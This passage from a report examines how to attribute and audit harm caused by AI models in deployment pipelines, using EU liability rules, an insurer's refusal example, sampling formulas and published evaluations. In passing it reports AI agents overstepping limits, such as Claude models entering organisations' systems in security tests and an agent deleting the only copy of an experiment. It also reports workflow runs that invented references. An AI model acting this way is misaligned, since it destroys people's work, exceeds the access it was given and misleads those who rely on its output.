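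Courts must presume causation when the claimant has established a defect and the damage is typical of that defect. They must also presume it when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult but the claimant shows that causation is likely. The court can then presume the defect too, if the claimant can't prove it. Defendants can rebut all these presumptions. A developer might do so by replaying the case many times with a correct model output and showing that the same harm would almost certainly have followed.

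#### Harm outside the Directive

The Directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of personal data files. Financial loss alone, discrimination and breaches of privacy don't qualify. A policyholder who is wrongly refused has usually lost only money, so they would have to rely on the insurance contract or another law. The Directive compensates only individuals, so the organisations whose systems Claude models entered during security tests couldn't use it.

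The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but later withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for liability rules after incidents involving AI agents, including harm during testing, before a product goes on sale. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that EU lawmakers are divided over bringing such rules back.

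### Where legal tests differ from a causal estimate

Legal tests can require less evidence than a good causal estimate does. A provider must report an incident when a causal link is reasonably likely, even if nobody has run a trial or replay. A court can presume causation when the technical evidence is too difficult to obtain. Neither the provider nor the court has to calculate how often the system causes harm.

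The Commission's draft also uses a different baseline, which is what would have happened without the malfunction. For the insurer, that means a correct recommendation. All 120 wrong refusals meet this test if the insurer would otherwise have paid, whereas only 70 met it in the earlier replay, which used the old rules as the baseline. The legal test also doesn't offset these refusals against the wrong refusals the model prevented. A model can therefore be better overall than its predecessor and still cause reportable incidents.

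In other respects the law requires more. Even a precise estimate of 120 wrong refusals doesn't show that the harm is serious enough to report, that the Directive covers that kind of harm, or that the product is defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and a claimant couldn't prove this just by showing that a better product exists, such as a rival model that makes half as many errors.

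Cases with two sufficient causes are harder, because neither counts as a cause under a strict "but for" test. An authority might avoid this result by emphasising the draft's phrase "in its concrete form", but the draft doesn't explain how to apply that phrase to such cases.

For these reasons, the number of incident reports or successful lawsuits is a poor measure of a model's effect. A safer model could be the subject of more reports than its predecessor because more companies use it or because its deployers keep better records.

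### Auditing the whole chain

Neumann and Singh argue that auditors should study cascades, the combined effects of components as each one changes what the next receives. Most existing audits test either a model alone or a finished application. Testing the model alone can miss what happens when other components use its output, while testing the finished application may reveal a problem without showing how it arose.

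In their example, an employee tells a company's mental-health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. Another service classifies all this as a crisis and sends a crisis plan to a language model, which writes a therapeutic reply. The result is a formal workplace report about a moment of stress. The language model could have done exactly what its input called for, so testing it alone might not reveal the problem.

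The argument fits the evidence that later steps can correct, amplify or ignore a model's errors. But Neumann and Singh propose research directions and don't test an audit method, so it is unclear how many additional problems these audits would find or what they would cost. Agents are harder to audit because they can choose different tools each time, so auditing one path may reveal little about the next.

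The main objection is that model developers can't answer for uses they never see. Raman and colleagues largely accept this for fairness, because a model that seems fair in one setting may do harm in another. Removing a behaviour everywhere can also prevent useful applications. For example, a model trained never to produce racist language might be unable to find clauses in old property deeds that barred people of certain races from owning homes.

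Raman and colleagues therefore propose different duties for each party. Developers would disclose which organisations use their models and in what fields, and pay for research into how their training decisions affect later uses. Deployers would disclose how they use the models and test them in those settings. They warn that without such disclosure, each party can blame the other while the harm continues. Commercially sensitive information could go to regulators or certification bodies instead of the public.

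The objection is a persuasive reason not to hold developers responsible for every downstream outcome, though a much weaker reason for them to withhold the evidence they have. The insurer's supplier can't know whether a clerk read an invoice, but it can record which model version answered each request and keep old versions available for reruns.

An audit of the insurer could start with a random sample of refusals. Of the 2,820 refusals the insurer sends each month, 120 are wrong, so a sample of 1,000 would contain about 43 wrong refusals. If 18 of the 120 began with a misread field, the sample would include only about six of them. The auditor would need a larger sample, or one weighted towards photographed invoices, to learn much about the reader. For each wrong refusal, the auditor would compare the fields with the invoice, ask the supplier to rerun the same model version with any corrections,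 and check what the clerk had seen.

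## Choosing what to evaluate

An auditor or insurer with a limited budget has to decide which parts of a pipeline to test. Attribution can guide that choice, because a test is most useful when it could lead to a change that prevents a lot of harm.

### Estimating avoidable harm

Let $N$ be the number of cases, $e$ the component's error rate, $p$ its pass-through rate, $s$ the average severity of an error that reaches someone, and $H_0$ the harm under the baseline. Then

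$$\text{avoidable harm} = N \times e \times p \times s - H_0.$$

For the insurer's model, 10,000 × 3% × 40% gives 120 wrong refusals a month. If each counts as one unit of harm and the old rules would have led to 90, the avoidable harm is 30 units a month. Comparing the model with the old rules helps the insurer decide whether to keep it. To choose a repair, the insurer should instead compare the current pipeline with the same pipeline after the repair.

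| Repair | Wrong refusals left each month | Prevented |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect document reader | 255 × 40% = 102 | 18 |
| Model's errors fall from 3% to 2% | 200 × 40% = 80 | 40 |
| Clerks' catch rate rises from 60% to 80% | 300 × 20% = 60 | 60 |

Reading every field correctly would prevent few wrong refusals, because only 45 of the model's 300 errors begin with a misread field. Better review would prevent more because it applies to all 300 errors.

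A test helps only if somebody acts on the result. Suppose an audit of the clerks' work has a 50% chance of leading to the higher catch rate, while another benchmark has only a 10% chance of leading to the lower error rate because the supplier has already run many. On average, the audit would prevent 30 wrong refusals a month and the benchmark would prevent 4.

### What the estimate assumes

The most important assumption is that the components' effects are independent, so clerks catch the same share of errors whichever component the insurer repairs. Without this assumption, the better model could prevent between 0 and 100 wrong refusals, and the perfect reader between 0 and 45, depending on which errors clerks would have caught anyway.

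The figure for the clerks is more certain, because raising the catch rate from 60% to 80% by definition means 60 more corrections. But clerks who overturn more refusals may also overturn correct ones. If they overturned 2% of the 2,700 correct refusals, the insurer would pay 54 invalid claims a month.

The gain from combining repairs can't be found by adding their separate gains either. Improving both the model and the review leaves 200 × 20%, or 40, wrong refusals. This prevents 80, while the separate gains add up to 100. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) reports a similar result for a programming agent. Added separately, three new components raised its benchmark score by a total of 11.1 percentage points and a fourth lowered it by 2.3, for a net gain of 8.8. All four together raised it by 7.3, partly because several made the agent repeat the same checks.

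Improving one component can make the whole pipeline worse. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) shows that this can happen even after engineers retrain the models that depend on the improved one. One cause is that the test used to judge the component may measure the wrong thing. For example, a new document reader might get more characters right overall but misread more dates, which matter most to the insurer. Another cause can arise when two models feed a third. An update can make one of the two more accurate but so similar to the other that the third loses useful information.

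Testing combinations of components can reveal some of these effects. *CAFE* (Lukassen, Weisser and colleagues, 2026) tested a question-answering system with three retrieval methods, three language models and a dummy step that did nothing. It ran all 18 combinations on 50 questions, and an AI judge scored the answers from 0 to 2. By its measure, retrieval explained much more of the variation than the choice of model did (0.228 against 0.052). The components also interacted. Going from no retrieval to the best method raised the smallest model's score by 1.23 points and the largest model's by only 0.65.

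Retrieval ranked so far ahead largely because one option was to retrieve nothing. Among the versions that retrieved documents, the better retrieval method added 0.23 points on average, and replacing the smallest model with the largest added about 0.25. A ranking of components therefore depends on which alternatives are tested, just as a model's effect depends on the baseline.

Rough priorities can still be useful. *IF-MAP* (2026) ranks the agents in a workflow by how much upgrading each would help. Across five replacement models, following its ranking produced 1.86 to 2.05 times the gain from upgrading an agent at random. Random choice is a weak baseline, though, and an engineer who knows the workflow would probably beat it too.

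### A better model or more review

The cost of each repair also matters. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, study a similar choice in public services. An employment office can improve its predictions of who will stay unemployed for a long time, or its staff can screen more people. The prediction-access ratio compares the two:

$$\text{PAR} = \frac{\text{gain from more screening}}{\text{gain from better prediction}}.$$

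The office should expand screening if the cost of doing so, divided by the cost of better prediction, is less than this ratio.

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues trained a model on German records that explained 15% of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed. Screening the 10% of jobseekers with the longest predicted unemployment found 28% of those who stayed unemployed for over a year, and screening 25% found 56%. When screening capacity was limited, adding 10 percentage points of capacity usually found more of these people than raising the variation explained by 10 points. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023), which introduced the ratio of these two gains, reached a similar conclusion from mathematical models. The two 10-point increases are on unrelated scales, so an office would also need to know what each costs before deciding how to spend its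 budget. The comparison also counts the people an office finds, and it may not help all of them.

For the insurer, the gain from better review is 1.5 times the gain from the better model (60/40), so better review is the better buy unless it costs more than 1.5 times as much. If the new model removed only errors that clerks miss, the ratio would fall to 0.6, so the insurer should find out which errors it removes before spending the money.

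### Four evaluation targets

An evaluation target is the thing a test measures. The insurer has four main options:

| Target | What a test can detect | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | Errors and dangerous behaviour on chosen inputs | Writing good test cases | Bad inputs and later corrections |
| Handoff between components | Missing fields, wrong formats and unnoticed errors | Access to both components | Faults that involve the rest of the pipeline |
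| Whole pipeline | Wrong final decisions | Test copies of every tool, and reviewers' time | Which part to repair, and what happens to people afterwards |
| Outcome | Harm and benefit compared with a baseline | Many cases and a long follow-up | The cause within the pipeline, and rare harms |

Handoff tests can find faults that an accuracy score misses. In a small manual trial, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that some versions of Claude added explanations when told to return only code, and one wrapped its answers in extra data. A person could easily ignore these additions, but they might stop the next program from reading the answer.

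A handoff test should also separate noticing a bad input from recovering from it, as *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (2026) does. The insurer's clerk might notice that an invoice is illegible and still uphold the refusal.

Whole-pipeline tests can reveal problems that don't appear when engineers test each stage separately. In *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to build seven stages of software for analysing fruit-fly behaviour. The agents reliably passed several stages on their own but passed them less often when they had to build the whole pipeline. Some of these stages were graded independently of earlier ones, so inherited errors could not explain the decline there. Agents using Claude Opus 4.6 solved the final statistical comparison on its own but never as part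 of the full task. Each agent attempted each task only three times, and newer agents may do better.

When a pipeline fails, it is hard to know what to fix. *Position* (2026), a critique of coding benchmarks, notes that a complete run can take hours and show only that something failed. Horstmann and colleagues inserted correct inputs partway through the pipeline to locate the failures. A successful final result can also hide damage. In the TRAVERSE research, it hid the fact that an agent had deleted the only copy of an experiment.

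Outcome tests are the most relevant but usually the slowest. IDinsight's *Adapting evaluation strategies in the era of generative AI* advises organisations to let a product stabilise before running a full impact study, because studying every version would cost too much. J-PAL's *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector* similarly recommends that funders match the evaluation to the product's stage.

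The Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026) suggests starting with at least 30 to 50 examples of ideal interactions. A set that size can expose obvious faults, but it is too small to measure a low error rate. A random sample of 50 valid claims has about a 22% chance of including none that the insurer's model gets wrong.

### The same language model in two workflows

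A model's own test score may be a poor guide to the system around it, as an experiment in June 2026 shows. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) put Claude Sonnet 4.6 into two workflows for social-science research. In both, agents chose a question, analysed a dataset and drafted a paper, and the reasoning steps common to both workflows used identical prompts.

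In the unconstrained workflow, the model also wrote the code that prepared the data and calculated the results, and each stage led automatically to the next. In the constrained workflow, fixed code prepared the data and calculated the results, and a person had to approve the research question, the method for establishing cause and effect, and the decision to publish.

Zhu and colleagues ran each workflow 25 times on each of four datasets, for 200 runs in total. Three experts checked the runs for critical failures, such as an impossible research question, an invalid causal method or an invented reference. They found at least one in 72% of the unconstrained runs and 16% of the constrained ones. The gap was largest on a Chinese population register from the Qing dynasty, where the rates were 88% and 16%. A test of the model alone would have given both workflows the same score.

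The 16% failure rate excludes flawed studies that a person refused to approve, because Zhu and colleagues counted those refusals as successful containment. By that measure, a workflow that rejected every study would have no failures. Among the constrained runs, 35% fell short of the experts' standard for causal methods, more than twice the share counted as failures. The result is good evidence that the constraints stopped bad studies from getting through, but it doesn't show how many useful studies the constrained runs produced.

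Another 80 runs, on two of the datasets, tested the two main constraints separately:

| Failure rate | Human approval | No human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code for data processing | 20% | 35% |
| No fixed code | 45% | 70% |

Removing both constraints raised the failure rate by 50 percentage points, while the increases from removing each one alone added up to 40. This could mean that the constraints reinforce each other. But each cell contains only 20 runs, so the 10-point difference amounts to two runs and could easily be due to chance.

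### Judging a predictor as an intervention

Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that an organisation should judge a deployed predictor as an intervention. A standard benchmark compares predictions with recorded results, but a deployed prediction has an effect only if it changes a decision and that decision changes what happens to someone. Accuracy doesn't guarantee either step. The Wisconsin school warnings ranked students well without clearly raising graduation rates, and judges in the Dane County bail trial often reached the recommended decision without seeing the recommendation.

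Liu and colleagues point out that a perfect predictor achieves nothing if staff ignore it, and that a weak one might still help by making decisions more consistent. They describe a pilot in which caseworkers received recommendations for which job programme would most help each person and largely ignored them. Their baseline is the "bureaucratic counterfactual", often a set of rules that prioritises certain categories of people.

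Treating a predictor as an intervention can also change what it should predict. Let $Y(0)$ be 1 if a refusal stays wrong without a second review, and $Y(1)$ be 1 if it stays wrong with one. For a claim with features $x$, an insurer could choose which refusals to review using either

$$E[Y(0)\mid x] \quad\text{or}\quad E[Y(0)-Y(1)\mid x].$$

The first expression is the risk that the refusal is wrong, and the second is the expected benefit of reviewing it. Suppose 20 of 100 refusals with photographed invoices are wrong, but a second reviewer would correct only 4 because the photographs are hard to read. Of 100 refusals with digital invoices, 10 are wrong and the reviewer would correct 8. If the reviewer has time for only 100 refusals and the insurer selects them by risk, even with accurate predictions, the reviewer would get the photographed invoices and correct 4 errors instead of 8. The insurer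 could estimate the benefit of review by giving randomly chosen refusals a second review.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that trials can be expensive or unethical, and that staff may pay more attention to a tool during a trial than in ordinary use. They add that organisations may disagree about what counts as a better outcome, or reuse a prediction for another purpose, as when employers consult credit scores. Liu and colleagues recommend using historical data before deployment and experiments afterwards where possible. Their argument is strongest when an organisation uses a predictor for a specific decision. The developer of a general-purpose model can't run such an evaluation alone, because the model has no single decision to improve.

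### Why pipeline tests go out of date

The results of a pipeline test apply only to the versions tested. Suppose the supplier's new model corrects 197 of the 300 old errors each month but makes 97 new ones, so the total falls to 200. If clerks still catch 60% of the 103 remaining old errors but only 30% of the unfamiliar new ones, 109 wrong refusals reach policyholders. The update would then prevent 11 wrong refusals a month, rather than the 40 it would prevent if clerks caught 60% of all errors.

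Updated models often make errors that their older versions did not. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied models that judge how relevant search results are. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was better overall than version 3.1, but with one prompt it misjudged 5.7% of the cases that the older version had judged correctly. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) compared successive versions of commercial models and found both reliable improvements and reliable regressions in all nine combinations of update and benchmark. It cites earlier measurements in which running each test only once missed 42% of the items that had reliably changed.

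The surrounding software can also suit one model better than another. *MuninAI* (2026) cites a benchmark in which a leading model slightly improved a general agent but made several specialised agents worse. In the paper's own tests, a new model's accuracy rose from 46.7% to 56.3% after changes to the software around it. The insurer could therefore mistake a formatting problem for a weak model.

Deployers often have little warning that a model will change. *AI Assurance* (2026) notes that providers may update hosted models without a clear record and retire versions within 12 to 18 months of their general release. *When the Model Retires* (2026) found that open-source applications made about four in five of their genuine moves away from a retired model after it had stopped responding to requests.

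The developer of a general-purpose model can't test every pipeline that uses it. Five components with four versions each can form 1,024 combinations in one product, and the developer may have thousands of customers whose systems it can't see.

### What model-level tests do well

Tests of the model alone are inexpensive and repeatable, and they can be run before release. They can reveal dangerous behaviour before anyone gets hurt, whereas an outcome study is possible only once people use the product. They can also show whether a new version is worse at a task when everything else is held constant.

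Model benchmarks are especially valuable to a developer because one improvement can reach many customers. Suppose 500 insurers run pipelines like the one in the example. Cutting the model's error rate from 3.0% to 2.9% would prevent only about four wrong refusals a month at each insurer, but about 2,000 across all of them. Raising one insurer's catch rate from 60% to 80% would prevent 60 a month. A model benchmark may therefore be an excellent investment for the developer even if it is a poor one for an individual insurer.

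Developers still need to check that their tests predict performance in real use. *ComponentBench* (2026) tests whether agents can operate individual parts of web pages, but it leaves the question of whether its scores predict success on complete tasks to future research.

### Sampling rare, severe cases

Suppose 60 of the insurer's 2,820 monthly refusals concern urgent medical treatment and six of those are wrong. A random audit of 282 refusals would have about a 53% chance of missing all six. The insurer could instead audit all 60 urgent refusals and a random 222 of the other 2,760.

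To estimate total harm from this uneven sample, the insurer divides the severity of each wrong refusal it finds, $s_i$, by the probability that the audit would include that refusal, $\pi_i$:

$$\hat{H}=\sum_i \frac{s_i}{\pi_i}.$$

Suppose a wrong urgent refusal is 50 times as harmful as a wrong ordinary one, and the audit finds all six wrong urgent refusals and nine wrong ordinary ones. The urgent refusals contribute 6 × 50, or 300. Each audited ordinary refusal represents about 12.4 ordinary refusals, so the nine contribute about 112. The estimated total is 412, close to the true 414.

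Severity can also change which repair comes first. If four of the six urgent errors began with a misread field, a perfect reader would prevent 4 × 50 + 14, or 214 units of harm. If the other two repairs worked equally well on urgent and ordinary claims, raising the clerks' catch rate to 80% would prevent 207 units, half the total, and the better model would prevent 138, so the reader would move from last place to first. If urgent errors were only 40 times as harmful as ordinary ones, the clerks would narrowly lead again. The insurer should therefore try several severity weights before relying on the ranking.

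Random testing before release can't rule out very rare failures. If a model completes 3,000 independent test cases without a severe failure, its failure rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, using a 95% confidence limit, or about 1,000 failures in a million uses. Developers should add cases based on past incidents, near misses and deliberately damaged inputs. These cases show whether a failure can happen, but estimating how often it does requires a random sample from actual use, which may also reveal harms that evaluators didn't anticipate.

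### An order of work for a deployer

1. Choose an outcome and a realistic baseline, such as wrong refusals under the old rules.
2. Audit a random sample of decisions, plus extra cases where an error would be severe. Use the results to estimate the error rate and pass-through rate.
3. Calculate the harm that each affordable repair would prevent, using a range of assumptions about which errors reviewers catch.
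4. Test the most promising repair on recorded cases. The insurer could correct the invoice fields and rerun the model, or give clerks more time on randomly chosen claims.
5. Keep a fixed set of important cases and past failures. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning such a set after any change to the model or prompts and after major changes to the documents. The insurer should also rerun it when the reader or the clerks' instructions change.
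6. Once the pipeline is stable, measure outcomes in a live trial. Center for Global Development recommends recording product versions and keeping a holdback group.

### An order of work for a model developer

A developer that sees only requests has less to work with, and its contracts may limit how closely it can read them.

1. Group requests by apparent use, and estimate how many cases each group contains and how severe an error could be. A required output format or a repeated set of instructions can suggest that another program will read the answer.
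2. Test the model on realistic inputs, including missing pages and contradictory fields, and check whether it reports the problem.
3. Estimate a range of harm. If the developer finds 300 errors in 10,000 claims but doesn't know the pass-through rate, the number of wrong refusals could be anywhere from 0 to 300.
4. Compare each new version with the old one case by case, with several runs of each, and check that its output still works with common software.
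5. Build a few test pipelines for the most common and most dangerous uses. These won't represent every customer, but they can show whether an improvement survives typical rules and reviews.
6. Ask a sample of deployers for audited totals, starting with the uses where the range of possible harm is widest, and replace those ranges with estimates.
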